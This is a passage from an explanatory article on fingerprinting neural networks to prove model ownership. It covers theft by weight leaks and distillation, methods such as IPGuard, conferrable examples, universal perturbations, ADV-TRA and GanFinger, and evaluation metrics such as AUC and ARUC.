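# Fingerprinting neural networks to prove ownership: how fingerprints are generated and how they are verified

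## Model theft and the two stages of fingerprinting

Neural network fingerprinting is a family of techniques for finding out whether one trained model is a copy or a descendant of another. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, that are set during training. Two networks trained separately end up with different weights and behave differently on some inputs, even if they do the same job equally well. A fingerprint is a record of traits that distinguish one model from others trained separately. The owner takes it from a finished model and later checks whether somebody else's model has the same traits.

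Owners have a lot of money at stake. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to identify large language models, cites a reported cost of over 100 million dollars to train OpenAI's GPT-4. Copying a model costs far less, and the owner cannot recognise the copy by looking once it runs on another company's servers under another name.

The *protected model* belongs to the owner, and the *suspect model* is the one whose origin is in question. The suspect model may be a *derived model*, made from the protected model, or an *independent model*, developed without access to the protected model but possibly for the same task or with the same data.

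### Classifiers and decision boundaries

Much of the research concerns classifiers, networks that sort inputs such as photographs into a fixed list of classes. For an input $x$, a classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and outputs the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

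Take a classifier with two classes, A and B, whose inputs are pairs of numbers $(x_1, x_2)$. Suppose the logit for A is $x_1 + x_2$ and the logit for B is always 3. The input (3, 2) has logits of 5 and 3, so the answer is A, with a probability of about 0.88. The input (1.6, 1.5) has logits of 3.1 and 3. The answer is again A, but with a probability of only 0.52. The *logit margin* expresses this difference. For a class $y$ it is the logit of $y$ minus the highest logit of any other class:

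$$g_y(x) = s_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} s_k(x)$$

For class A, the margin is 2 at the first input and 0.1 at the second. It is zero on the line $x_1 + x_2 = 3$, the *decision boundary*, where the answer switches from one class to the other. With more than two classes, the boundary is all inputs where the two highest logits are equal. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) used this definition for one of the first fingerprinting methods.

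Two classifiers can agree on almost every ordinary photograph and still have different decision boundaries, because a boundary's exact position depends on accidents of training such as the random starting weights. This makes the boundary useful for identifying a model.

Language models fit the same description, computing a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could follow the text so far. The software running the model usually picks the next token at random according to probabilities computed from the logits, so the same question can produce different answers.

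### Two routes of theft

A thief can take the weights themselves. Cao and colleagues list malware, dishonest insiders and attacks that infer a model's details from the behaviour of the hardware it runs on as ways to do this. In one real case, in January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a large language model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports that the head of the French company Mistral later confirmed it was an internal Mistral model, leaked by an employee of a business partner. The same survey describes a licence breach that involved no theft. The team behind Llama3-V, a 2024 model, had built it on another group's openly released model without proper attribution, and withdrew it after public scrutiny.

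Anyone who has the weights can change them. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on new data, *pruning* removes the weights that matter least, *quantisation* stores the weights with fewer digits, and *merging* combines the weights of several models. A thief may do any of this to hide the model's origin or for ordinary engineering reasons, such as fitting the model onto a phone. A fingerprint has to survive the changes in either case.

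A thief can also copy a model without taking its weights, by sending it a large number of inputs, recording its outputs and training a new network to reproduce them. This is *distillation*, also called model extraction in the security literature. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) point out in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* that a company selling access to a model cannot rule this out, since answering queries is the service it sells. The new network can have a different architecture and contains none of the old weights, but it inherits the protected model's behaviour, including its errors. If the protected model labels a dog as a cat, the thief's network is trained to do the same, whereas a network trained on correct labels would be taught to call it a dog.

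Distillation has become the more prominent complaint. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI extended the accusation to six Chinese companies in a joint cybersecurity advisory. Later that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation, active since early July, to extract the internal reasoning that the company withholds from its models' final answers.

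A fingerprint match between two models is evidence of descent, but whether that descent broke a contract or a law depends on facts outside both models. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, which laboratories routinely apply to their own models to make cheaper versions. Governments now mainly propose other defences against illicit copying. The three immediate steps that the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend are to detect suspicious accounts and traffic, to alter the responses those accounts receive, and to share intelligence between companies. These steps apply while the copying is under way, whereas fingerprinting applies once a finished suspect model exists.

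### Generation and verification

A fingerprinting method consists of two procedures. In *fingerprint generation*, the owner starts from the protected model $P$, and in some methods also its training data $D$, and obtains a fingerprint $F$:

$$\mathrm{Generate}(P, D) \rightarrow F = \{(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_n, y_n)\}$$

Each $x_i$ is a test input and each $y_i$ is the protected model's response to it, which the owner expects a derived model to share. Cao and colleagues used 100 such pairs. In *fingerprint verification*, somebody sends the test inputs to a suspect model $S$, compares its responses with the recorded ones, and obtains a score $\alpha$ and a verdict:

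$$\mathrm{Verify}(F, S) \rightarrow \alpha, \quad \text{with the verdict "derived" if } \alpha \geq \theta$$

The verifier fixes the threshold $\theta$ beforehand, and choosing it well is a separate problem. For language models, a fingerprint can be a set of statistics computed from the weights instead of a list of inputs and responses. The two stages stay the same, but $\alpha$ then measures how similar the two models' statistics are.

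The owner generates the fingerprint after training and usually keeps it secret, because a thief who knew the test inputs could program the stolen model to respond differently to only those inputs. Verification may come years later, when a suspect model turns up, and an auditor or a court's expert could perform it instead of the owner. Cao and colleagues treat a positive verdict as a reason to collect other evidence and perhaps file a lawsuit.

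The two stages also differ in what the person doing the work can see. *White-box access* lets them read a model's weights and internal activity, while *black-box access* lets them only send inputs and observe outputs. Some black-box services return a probability for every class, and others return only the winning label. Liu and colleagues add an intermediate grey-box level, at which some internal information is visible. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes "no-box" verification, in which the investigator cannot query the suspect model and has only outputs that have circulated on the internet.

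Owners always have white-box access to their own models, so during generation they can calculate exactly how a small change to an input would change each logit. At verification they often have only black-box access, because the thief runs the model as an online service. They can read the suspect model's weights if the other party has published them, but otherwise, as Sun and colleagues note, they usually need help from an enforcement agency. Many methods therefore use the owner's full knowledge of the protected model to construct queries for which the suspect model's outputs are informative even without its weights.

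Verification is more reliable when the verifier can read the model's weights than when it can only see the outputs. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which proposes a black-box method for language models, attributes this to a model's parameters being stable while its outputs are partly random.

### Robustness and uniqueness

A fingerprint is useful if derived models match it and independent models do not. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, state both requirements formally. Let $\mathcal{V}_P$ be the set of all models derived from $P$ and $\mathcal{I}_P$ the set of all models independent of it. For every pair $(x, y)$ in the fingerprint:

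- *Robustness* requires $P'(x) = y$ for every model $P'$ in $\mathcal{V}_P$.
- *Uniqueness* requires $I(x) \neq y$ for every model $I$ in $\mathcal{I}_P$.

No real fingerprint is known to satisfy these conditions, because both sets are infinite and nobody can check every model in them. Researchers instead build a sample of each set. Yang, Geng and colleagues tested each protected model against 120 derived and 120 independent models. Cao and colleagues used 15 derived and 80 independent models for their smallest image task, and 10 of each for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

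Which networks count as independent is partly a matter of convention. Cao and colleagues count two networks as independent even if they have the same architecture and the same public training data, provided that each developer trained their own. For each of two image tasks, they trained 50 networks with the same architecture and training data as the protected model. This is a harder test of uniqueness than comparing the protected model with networks of a different design.

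The two requirements are in tension, as the two-class example shows. Suppose an independent developer's classifier has a margin for class A of $x_1 + 1.2x_2 - 3.5$. At the input (3, 2) this margin is 1.9, so the classifier answers A, as the protected model does. Any competent classifier gets this easy input right, so it can't be used to tell the two models apart. At (1.6, 1.5) the margin is −0.1, so the independent classifier answers B while the protected model answers A.

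Now suppose a thief fine-tunes a stolen copy of the protected model, and the logit for B rises from 3 to 3.05. At (1.6, 1.5) the copy's answer is still A, so it still matches the protected model. If the logit for B rises to 3.2 instead, the answer there becomes B and no longer matches, though the copy still matches at (3, 2). Choosing inputs closer to the boundary tends to improve uniqueness but reduce robustness. Many methods use the techniques behind adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err) to find suitable inputs.

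Sun and colleagues write the compromise as a single quantity for the owner to minimise:

$$\sum_{I} \mathrm{sim}(P, I) \; - \; \lambda \sum_{P'} \mathrm{sim}(P, P')$$

Here "sim" is the similarity between two models' responses to the test. The first sum runs over independent models and the second over derived ones. $\lambda$ sets how much uniqueness the owner will give up to gain robustness. Its value depends on whether a missed theft or a false accusation would do more damage.

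### Matching rates, error rates and AUC

The usual score for a suspect is its *matching rate*, $\alpha = m/n$, where $m$ is the number of the $n$ test inputs on which it gives the expected response. In practice, a derived model doesn't have to match on every input. The invented figures below show results for ten suspects tested on a fingerprint of 20 inputs, with verdicts at two possible thresholds.

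| Suspect | True origin | Matches out of 20 | Matching rate | Verdict at 0.60 | Verdict at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Derived (pruned) | 19 | 0.95 | Derived | Derived |
| D2 | Derived (quantised) | 18 | 0.90 | Derived | Derived |
| D3 | Derived (lightly fine-tuned) | 16 | 0.80 | Derived | Derived |
| D4 | Derived (heavily fine-tuned) | 13 | 0.65 | Derived | Derived |
| D5 | Derived (distilled) | 8 | 0.40 | Independent | Derived |
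| I1 | Independent | 10 | 0.50 | Independent | Derived |
| I2 | Independent | 7 | 0.35 | Independent | Independent |
| I3 | Independent | 6 | 0.30 | Independent | Independent |
| I4 | Independent | 4 | 0.20 | Independent | Independent |
| I5 | Independent | 3 | 0.15 | Independent | Independent |

The *true positive rate* is the share of derived models that the method correctly calls derived. The *false positive rate* is the share of independent models that it wrongly calls derived. At a threshold of 0.60, the true positive rate is 4/5, or 0.8, and the false positive rate is 0. At 0.40, the method also calls the distilled model derived, which raises the true positive rate to 1, but it wrongly calls I1 derived too, which raises the false positive rate to 0.2. The false positive rate of 0 at the higher threshold is uncertain because it is based on only five independent models. A method that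 wrongly called one in three independent models derived would still make no mistakes on a random sample of five about 13 percent of the time.

To compare methods without choosing a threshold, researchers use the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen derived model scores higher than a randomly chosen independent one. The table gives 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of a derived and an independent model. The derived model scores higher in every pair except D5 and I1, so the AUC is 24/25, or 0.96. Random guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. For classifiers of small colour photographs, Yang, Geng and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.957 for their own method and 0.715 for *IPGuard*.

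A high AUC can be misleading because, as Cao and colleagues observe, it reaches 1 whenever every derived model outscores every independent one, however narrow the gap. A narrow gap is risky because the next suspect's score may fall inside it. They preferred a measure that is higher when both error rates stay low over a wide range of thresholds.

The AUC also gives weight to false positive rates that no court or company would accept, so detection at a low false positive rate matters more to an owner who is about to accuse someone. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, tested language-model fingerprints with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the protected model. A simple baseline, which scored suspects by how probable their answers were under the protected model, had an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.946 for their own black-box method,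 TOPF. But with the false positive rate held at 3 percent, TOPF caught 93 percent of derived models, while the baseline caught 72 percent.

The same experiments measured the advantage of white-box access. With Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as the protected model, and again at a false positive rate of 3 percent, three white-box methods each caught 92 percent of derived models. Four earlier black-box methods caught between 35 and 41 percent, and TOPF caught 89 percent. The derived models were made by changes such as fine-tuning, merging, quantisation and new system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's text). The tests did not include distillation, the kind of copying that Anthropic and OpenAI have complained of, so the figures do not show how well these methods detect it.

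### Fingerprints and watermarks

A *watermark* serves the same purpose as a fingerprint, but the owner deliberately puts it into the model. In one common design, the owner picks unusual inputs, assigns them arbitrary labels and adds them to the training data. A suspect model that reproduces those labels was probably derived from the marked model. In another design, the owner adds a term to the training objective that pushes chosen weights towards a secret pattern.

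Inserting a watermark can make a model less accurate. Cao and colleagues cite a case in which 20 watermark inputs cut the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier by 0.5 percentage points. For comparison, they note that one well-known redesign of such a network gained about one point after a long search. Watermarking also doesn't help when a model is already in use and its owner cannot easily retrain it. Fingerprinting avoids both problems because it does not change the model.

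Unlike a fingerprint, a watermark points to a particular person, because only someone who controlled the training could have put it there. Anyone who holds an unmodified model, including a thief, can extract a fingerprint from it. Sun and colleagues conclude that fingerprinting is better suited to official bodies that audit models than to individual developers defending their own. That may be too pessimistic, since an owner can register a fingerprint before any dispute begins, but dishonest accusers can still exploit fingerprinting's weakness.

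In the literature on language models, some authors also call inserted marks fingerprints. Liu and colleagues found that training a model to give a set reply to a secret phrase is called both "instructional fingerprinting" and "backdoor watermarking", and they consider the first name misleading. Xu and colleagues accept the wider usage and separate *intrinsic* fingerprints, which the owner finds in the model, from *invasive* ones, which the owner inserts. They note that the term originally covered only the intrinsic kind.

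## Generating test inputs near a classifier's decision boundary

Ordinary photographs make poor test inputs for fingerprinting a classifier because independent models usually give them the same labels as the protected model. In *GanFinger* (Ren, Yan and colleagues, 2023), independent networks of five architectures agreed with the protected model on 87 to 90 percent of 100 random photographs. Most fingerprinting methods therefore use the techniques behind adversarial examples to construct inputs close to the protected model's decision boundary.

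### Adversarial examples

For a classifier $f$ and an input $x$ with the correct label $y$, an *adversarial example* is a slightly altered input $\hat{x}$ that the classifier mislabels, found by solving

$$\min_{\hat{x}} \|\hat{x} - x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\hat{x}) \neq y$$

The bars stand for the size of the change, such as the straight-line distance between two images when each pixel value is a coordinate. In the *targeted* version, the attacker also chooses which wrong label the classifier should give.

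Anyone with white-box access to a classifier can use its gradients to find adversarial examples. The gradient of a logit shows whether a small increase in each pixel would raise or lower that logit, and by how much. Changing the pixels to lower the correct class's logit and raise another's will eventually move the image across the decision boundary. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step of fixed size, which is quick but often ends far beyond the boundary. Carlini and Wagner's method searches for the smallest change that changes the classification, so it ends close to the boundary, but Cao and colleagues needed about 20 minutes to produce a single ImageNet input with it.

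Separately trained networks have different boundaries because many boundaries fit the same training examples about equally well. Different random starting weights lead training to different local minima of the error, which are settings of the weights that no small change improves. A thief who fine-tunes or prunes a stolen copy starts from the protected model's trained weights, so the copy's boundary starts out identical and usually moves only a little.

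Cao and colleagues measured the difference on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The 50 independent networks that shared the protected model's architecture and training data each labelled between 91 and 92 percent of new photographs correctly. On inputs near the protected model's boundary, none of the 50 gave the same label as the protected model more than 9 percent of the time.

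### Searching close to the boundary

The method behind that measurement, IPGuard, starts from an image that the protected model assigns to class $i$. The owner picks another class $j$ and alters the image to minimise

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(s_i(x) - s_j(x) + k\big) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\max_{t \neq i,j} s_t(x) - s_i(x)\big)$$

Here $s_i(x)$ is the logit for class $i$, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The first term is zero when the logit for $j$ exceeds the logit for $i$ by at least $k$, and the second is zero when no class besides $j$ has a higher logit than $i$. When both are zero, $i$ and $j$ are the top two classes, and the image is on the $j$ side of the boundary between them. The search stops there, so $k$ controls how far past the boundary the test input lies and therefore the balance between robustness and uniqueness.

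For example, the two-class classifier used earlier, in which the logit for A is $x_1 + x_2$ and the logit for B is always 3, labels the input (3, 2) as A. With B as the target and $k = 0.2$, the objective is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2.8)$, since there is no third class. It starts at 2.2. Lowering both coordinates by 0.55 gives (2.45, 1.45) and halves the objective to 1.1. A second step of the same size gives (1.9, 0.9), where the objective is zero and the classifier labels the input B. Starting from (1.2, 0.8), which the classifier labels B, with A as the target gives a second test input, (1.8, 1.4), whose expected label is A.

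Suppose a thief fine-tunes a stolen copy, so that its logit for A becomes $1.02x_1 + 0.97x_2$ and its logit for B becomes 2.95. There are also two independent classifiers: a new one, whose margin for A is $1.4x_1 + 0.6x_2 - 3$, and the earlier one, whose margin is $x_1 + 1.2x_2 - 3.5$. All three suspects agree with the protected model at both starting inputs. They differ at the test inputs:

| Model | Margin for A at (1.9, 0.9) | Margin for A at (1.8, 1.4) | Answers | Matching rate |
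|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected model | −0.20 | 0.20 | B, A | 1.0 |
| Altered copy | −0.14 | 0.24 | B, A | 1.0 |
| Independent model 1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | A, A | 0.5 |
| Independent model 2 | −0.52 | −0.02 | B, B | 0.5 |

At (1.9, 0.9), the altered copy still matches, but independent model 1 does not. Independent model 2 matches there by chance but does not match at the other input, which is why a fingerprint needs many test inputs from different parts of the boundary. Cao and colleagues found that 10,000 test inputs worked almost no better than 100.

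IPGuard worked best when it started from training images and targeted the class to which the protected model assigned the lowest probability. It is much faster than Carlini and Wagner's method because it does not try to keep the changes to each image small. Generating 100 test inputs for CIFAR-10 took 38 seconds, compared with five and a half hours for Carlini and Wagner's method. For ImageNet, it took about two hours, compared with 34 hours.

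In their main experiment, the derived models came from fine-tuning, pruning and retraining with a reset final layer. On CIFAR-10, the derived models matched on 71 to 100 percent of the test inputs, and the independent models on at most 9 percent. On CIFAR-100, 14 derived models matched on at least 99 percent and 80 independent ones on at most 2 percent. On ImageNet, the derived models matched on at least 90 percent and the independent ones on at most 1 percent. These gaps may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose $k$ to give the best score on the same suspect models.

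IPGuard's original evaluation did not include distillation, and the method is weak against it. When Lukas and colleagues tested IPGuard on CIFAR-10, distilled models gave the expected label for 17.6 percent of the test inputs and independent models for 16.3 percent, so the two were nearly indistinguishable. A distilled network usually starts from new random weights and forms a new boundary as it learns from the protected model's answers. Those answers constrain the boundary, but not precisely enough to determine which side a very close point will fall on.

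### Conferrable examples

Lukas and colleagues looked for inputs that keep their wrong labels after distillation. They built on transferability, which means that an adversarial example that fools one network often fools others too. Fingerprinting needs inputs that fool distilled copies of the protected model but not independent models. They called these inputs *conferrable* and expected some to exist because distilled networks inherit the protected model's errors.

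Let $\mathrm{Transfer}(\mathcal{M}, x, t)$ be the share of the models in a set $\mathcal{M}$ that give input $x$ the wrong label $t$. With $\mathcal{S}$ as a set of distilled models and $\mathcal{R}$ as a set of independent ones, the conferrability score is

$$\mathrm{Confer}(x, t) = \mathrm{Transfer}(\mathcal{S}, x, t)\,\big(1 - \mathrm{Transfer}(\mathcal{R}, x, t)\big)$$

The score is 1 if every distilled model outputs $t$ and no independent model does. If 80 percent of the distilled models and 30 percent of the independent models output $t$, the score is 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.56.

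To compute the score, the owner needs examples of both kinds of model. For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 18 networks on the protected model's labels and 18 on the correct labels. A share of models changes in jumps and therefore has no useful gradient, so they combined the 36 networks into one smooth function. For each class, this function multiplies the distilled networks' average output by one minus the independent networks' average output, and a softmax turns the results into probabilities $E_t(x)$. Starting from an ordinary image $x_0$, the search looks for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

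$$H\big(1, \max_t E_t(x')\big) - H\big(P(x_0), P(x')\big) + H\big(P(x'), \bar{S}(x')\big)$$

$P$ is the protected model, $\bar{S}$ is the distilled networks' average output, and $H$ is cross-entropy, a penalty for assigning low probability to the desired answer. The first term is small when the distilled networks favour some class that the independent ones do not. The second has a minus sign, so it decreases when the protected model's own answer changes. The third is small when the distilled networks agree with the protected model. A separate limit, $\epsilon$, caps the change to any pixel.

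The owner then keeps only the inputs with a conferrability score of at least 0.95. Each set has 18 networks, and a single unintended response lowers the score to 17/18, or 0.944, so an input passes only if all 36 networks respond as intended.

Lukas and colleagues tested 100 of these inputs on ten retrained networks, some distilled and some independent, that had not been used to generate them. Their method had an AUC of 1.0, compared with 0.63 for IPGuard. On 100 classes from a reduced-size version of ImageNet, distilled models gave the expected label for 76 to 99 percent of the inputs, and independent models for 34 to 61 percent.

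The independent models' matching rates are high, given how strictly the owner selects the inputs. On CIFAR-10 they also exceeded 50 percent, compared with 10 percent for random guessing among the ten classes. Lukas and colleagues found that the wrong labels came mostly from pairs of similar classes. An independent network that mislabels an altered image of a cat will probably label it "dog", just as the protected model does. Networks trained on the same data also tend to share weaknesses. The threshold must therefore be much higher than IPGuard's results suggest, and the researchers set it at 75 percent for one typical value of $\epsilon$.

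The method is also slow. Ren and colleagues later found that generating a CIFAR-10 fingerprint took 56,668 seconds, or almost 16 hours, not counting the time spent training the extra networks, compared with 163 seconds for IPGuard. Lukas and colleagues concede that the method may be impractical when training even one model is prohibitively expensive.

### One perturbation for many inputs

An adversarial example carries information about the boundary only in its own neighbourhood. Distillation can change those local details and still reproduce the boundary's overall shape. Peng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to capture the overall shape with a *universal perturbation*, a single change $v$ that alters the classifier's answer for almost any image to which it is added:

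$$\Pr_x\big[f(x + v) \neq f(x)\big] \geq 1 - \delta, \qquad \|v\| \leq \xi$$

The constant $\delta$ is the share of images for which the change may fail, and $\xi$ limits its size.

In the two-class example, adding (−1.2, −1.2) lowers the margin for A by 2.4, so the model now classifies every A input with a margin below 2.4 as B. The same change works for all of them because the boundary is a straight line, so the shortest direction across it is the same everywhere. A real network's boundary is curved, but the shortest directions across it still lie mostly within a few dimensions, and universal perturbations use these shared directions. Peng and colleagues compared the directions between networks trained on FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. By their measure, independent models differed from the protected model about three times as much as distilled models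 did.

The owner cannot calculate a suspect's universal perturbations without its weights, but can add the protected model's perturbation to some images and see how the suspect responds. The fingerprint of a model $f$ consists of its outputs before and after the change:

$$F(f) = [f(x_1),\, f(x_1 + v),\, \ldots,\, f(x_n),\, f(x_n + v)]$$

Each output is a list of class probabilities. Adding $v$ should sharply reduce a derived model's confidence in its original answers and affect an independent model less. To cover different parts of the boundary, the owner sorts the training images into $n$ clusters by their activations in the protected model's last layer, then takes one image from each cluster. Peng and colleagues used 100 images and found little benefit beyond about 70.

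This method compares fingerprints using a second neural network, the encoder, instead of counting matching labels. The encoder converts each fingerprint into a vector, and the similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the protected model's vector and the suspect's. The owner trains the encoder on five distilled and five independent models so that the distilled models' vectors point the same way as the protected model's and the independent models' vectors point in different directions. This requires ten extra classifiers, compared with 36 for conferrable examples.

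The main experiment used 241 networks for FashionMNIST and 81 each for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. All the derived models came from distillation. The AUC was 1.0, 1.0 and 0.98 on the three image sets, compared with 0.83, 0.75 and 0.61 for IPGuard. On CIFAR-10, the average similarity was about 0.99 for distilled models and between 0.05 and 0.30 for independent ones. The gap was narrower on TinyImageNet, where the distilled models recovered only 40 percent of the protected model's performance.

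IPGuard has no encoder, so this comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the universal perturbation. Peng and colleagues therefore also ran their encoder with a separate adversarial perturbation for each image. This separated the scores of distilled and independent models less clearly, which suggests that the universal perturbation contributes to the improvement.

### Paths across several boundaries

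The next method, ADV-TRA, goes back to comparing labels and needs no additional networks. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *United We Stand, Divided We Fall*, saw two problems with isolated test inputs. A slight shift in the boundary can change the answer at a nearby point, and two unrelated models may happen to have similar boundaries in one small region. They replaced each isolated input with a *trajectory*, a sequence of images that starts in one class and moves step by step into another:

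$$x_{i+1} = x_i - s_i \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L(P, x_i, t)\big)$$

$L$ measures how far the protected model $P$ is from answering with the target class $t$, and $s_i$ is the amount by which each pixel changes at step $i$. If every step were the same size, some trajectories would cross the boundary almost at once and others would need a great many queries. ADV-TRA therefore adjusts the steps until exactly the last of $l$ images crosses. It shrinks all the steps if the crossing comes too early and enlarges them if it comes too late. It also minimises

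$$\sum_i (a\,s_i - s_{i+1})^2, \qquad 0 < a < 1$$

which makes each step about $a$ times as long as the one before, so that the images lie closer together near the boundary. A further penalty discourages backward steps. Finally, ADV-TRA repeats the steps in reverse order to continue the trajectory an equal distance beyond the boundary.

In the two-class example, a trajectory starts from (3, 2) with $l = 3$, $a = 0.5$ and steps of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.16. The first three points are (2.36, 1.36), (2.04, 1.04) and (1.88, 0.88), which the protected model labels A, A and B. The reversed steps add three more points, all of which it labels B. The thief's altered copy gives the same six labels. Independent model 1 gives a different label only at the third point, and independent model 2 only at the second.

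Because a difference of one label in six is weak evidence, ADV-TRA joins trajectories end to end, so that the last image of a trajectory from class 0 to class 1 is the first image of one from class 1 to class 2. Ten such trajectories were enough for both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The score is the *mutation rate*, the share of images that the suspect model labels differently from the protected model. A rate below 0.5 counts as a match. The owner repeats the test with many joined trajectories and calculates the *detection rate*, the share that match.

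For CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues tested 50 independent models and 50 models derived by fine-tuning, pruning and adversarial training (further training on adversarial examples). The average mutation rate for each kind of model ranged from 0.03 to 0.39 among derived models and from 0.71 to 0.79 among independent ones. The detection rate was at least 61 percent for every kind of derived model and at most 14 percent for every kind of independent model. The AUC was 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 0.96 on ImageNet.

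They also ran three earlier methods on CIFAR-10, all of which had separated derived from independent models perfectly in their own papers:

| Method | AUC in its own paper | AUC in the ADV-TRA paper |
|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | 1.00 (from the matching rates) | 0.77 |
| Conferrable examples | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Universal perturbation | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| ADV-TRA | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The same thing then happened to ADV-TRA, whose AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.88 in Yang and colleagues' 2026 comparison. Researchers decide which alterations to test, and they tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Results for the same method can differ widely between papers. In the ADV-TRA experiment, IPGuard had a detection rate of 63 percent for independent networks with the protected model's architecture and training data, whereas in Cao and colleagues' experiment no such network matched on more than 9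 percent of the inputs. A perfect score in a method's original paper is therefore weak evidence that the method will work on an unfamiliar suspect.

### Training a network to generate test inputs

All these methods run a new search for each fingerprint, which becomes a burden if the owner updates the model often. The alterations can also be conspicuous, which helps a thief to spot the test inputs and block them. Ren and colleagues addressed both problems with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. In their method, GanFinger, a generator $G$ receives an ordinary image $x$ and produces a perturbation, which gives the altered image $x' = x + G(x)$. A discriminator tries to tell altered images from untouched ones. The generator learns to minimise

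$$L_{\text{adv}} + 5L_{\text{GAN}} + 5L_{\text{hinge}} + 10L_{\text{conf}}$$

$L_{\text{adv}}$ is small when the protected model gives $x'$ a chosen wrong label, and $L_{\text{GAN}}$ is small when the discriminator mistakes $x'$ for an untouched image. $L_{\text{hinge}}$ penalises perturbations above a set size. The last term applies the idea of conferrable examples, using 20 derived models $P'_i$ and 20 independent models $I_j$:

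$$L_{\text{conf}} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \mathrm{KL}\big(P(x'), P'_i(x')\big) - \frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20} \mathrm{KL}\big(P(x'), I_j(x')\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ. Minimising $L_{\text{conf}}$ moves the derived models' outputs closer to the protected model's and the independent models' outputs further from them.

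The fingerprint contains both the original and the altered version of each image. The suspect model's score is the share of altered images that it mislabels in the same way as the protected model, minus the share of originals that the two models label differently. Ren and colleagues included the originals partly to stop a dishonest accuser from passing off ordinary photographs as a fingerprint.

They reported results as ARUC, the measure that Cao and colleagues had proposed as an alternative to AUC:

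$$\mathrm{ARUC} = \int_0^1 \min\{R(\theta), U(\theta)\}\, d\theta$$

$R(\theta)$ and $U(\theta)$ are the shares of derived and independent models, respectively, that the method classifies correctly at threshold $\theta$. If every derived model scores 0.9 and every independent model scores 0.3, both shares are 1 for thresholds between 0.3 and 0.9, and one of them is 0 everywhere else. The ARUC is therefore 0.6, while the AUC is 1.

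The experiment used 186 CIFAR-10 networks: the protected model, 60 networks for training and checking the generator, and 125 suspects, 100 of which were derived from the protected model, mostly by distillation. GanFinger had an ARUC of 0.847, compared with 0.672 for MetaFinger, the best earlier method tested. It generated a fingerprint in 49 seconds, less than a third of IPGuard's time. That time again excludes training the extra networks, and GanFinger needs even more of them than the conferrable-example method does. When it was trained with five derived and five independent models instead of 20 of each, its ARUC fell to 0.632.

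*MarginFinger* (Liu and Zhong, 2024) describes a generator that doesn't need such a collection of networks. It uses a conditional generative adversarial network, which generates images for a specified class, and adds a loss that controls each image's distance from the protected model's boundary. Liu and Zhong tested it against three kinds of model extraction, as well as fine-tuning, pruning and transfer learning (adapting a model to a new task). Its ARUC was 0.186 on CIFAR-10 and 0.153 on TinyImageNet.

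Those were improvements of 400 and 380 percent over the best earlier method in the same tests, but the scores are low. An ARUC of 0.186 could mean perfect separation over less than a fifth of the possible thresholds, or poor separation over a wider range. The second explanation fits Yang and colleagues' results better, since MarginFinger's AUC on CIFAR-10 was only 0.67 in their comparison. Generating test inputs without the extra networks takes less computation, but it leaves the owner with no direct way to check, before a dispute, how other models respond to those inputs.

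An owner can also generate many candidate inputs and choose among them. *Boosting the Uniqueness of Neural Networks Fingerprints with Informative Triggers* (Zhang et al., 2025) selects inputs by marginal mutual information, which is how much the answer to one more input would reduce the uncertainty left by the inputs already chosen. If every model gives the same answer at some third point as at (1.9, 0.9), the third point adds nothing once (1.9, 0.9) has been chosen, however well it separates the models by itself. Zhang and colleagues report that this selection makes tracing more accurate and efficient, and that owners can add it to any existing fingerprinting method.

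## How far from the boundary a test input should lie

Moving test inputs further from the boundary tends to make a fingerprint more robust but less unique. Lukas and colleagues measured both effects by varying the limit on how much any pixel of a conferrable example may change. When they raised the limit from 0.01 to 0.15, the share of inputs given the expected label rose from 85 to 98 percent for derived models and from 42 to 75 percent for independent models.

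Cao and colleagues set the distance between test inputs and the boundary by trial for IPGuard. Yang and colleagues tried to calculate it with AnaFP (for "analytical fingerprinting"), which derives a lower and an upper limit on the distance for each test input. The derivation is mostly sound, but it needs worst-case values, and the method only works in practice when typical values replace them.

### From anchor to test input

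In the first of AnaFP's four steps, the owner selects *anchors*, training inputs that the protected model classifies correctly with a large logit margin (at least 8 in most of the experiments). Independent models usually classify these inputs correctly too.

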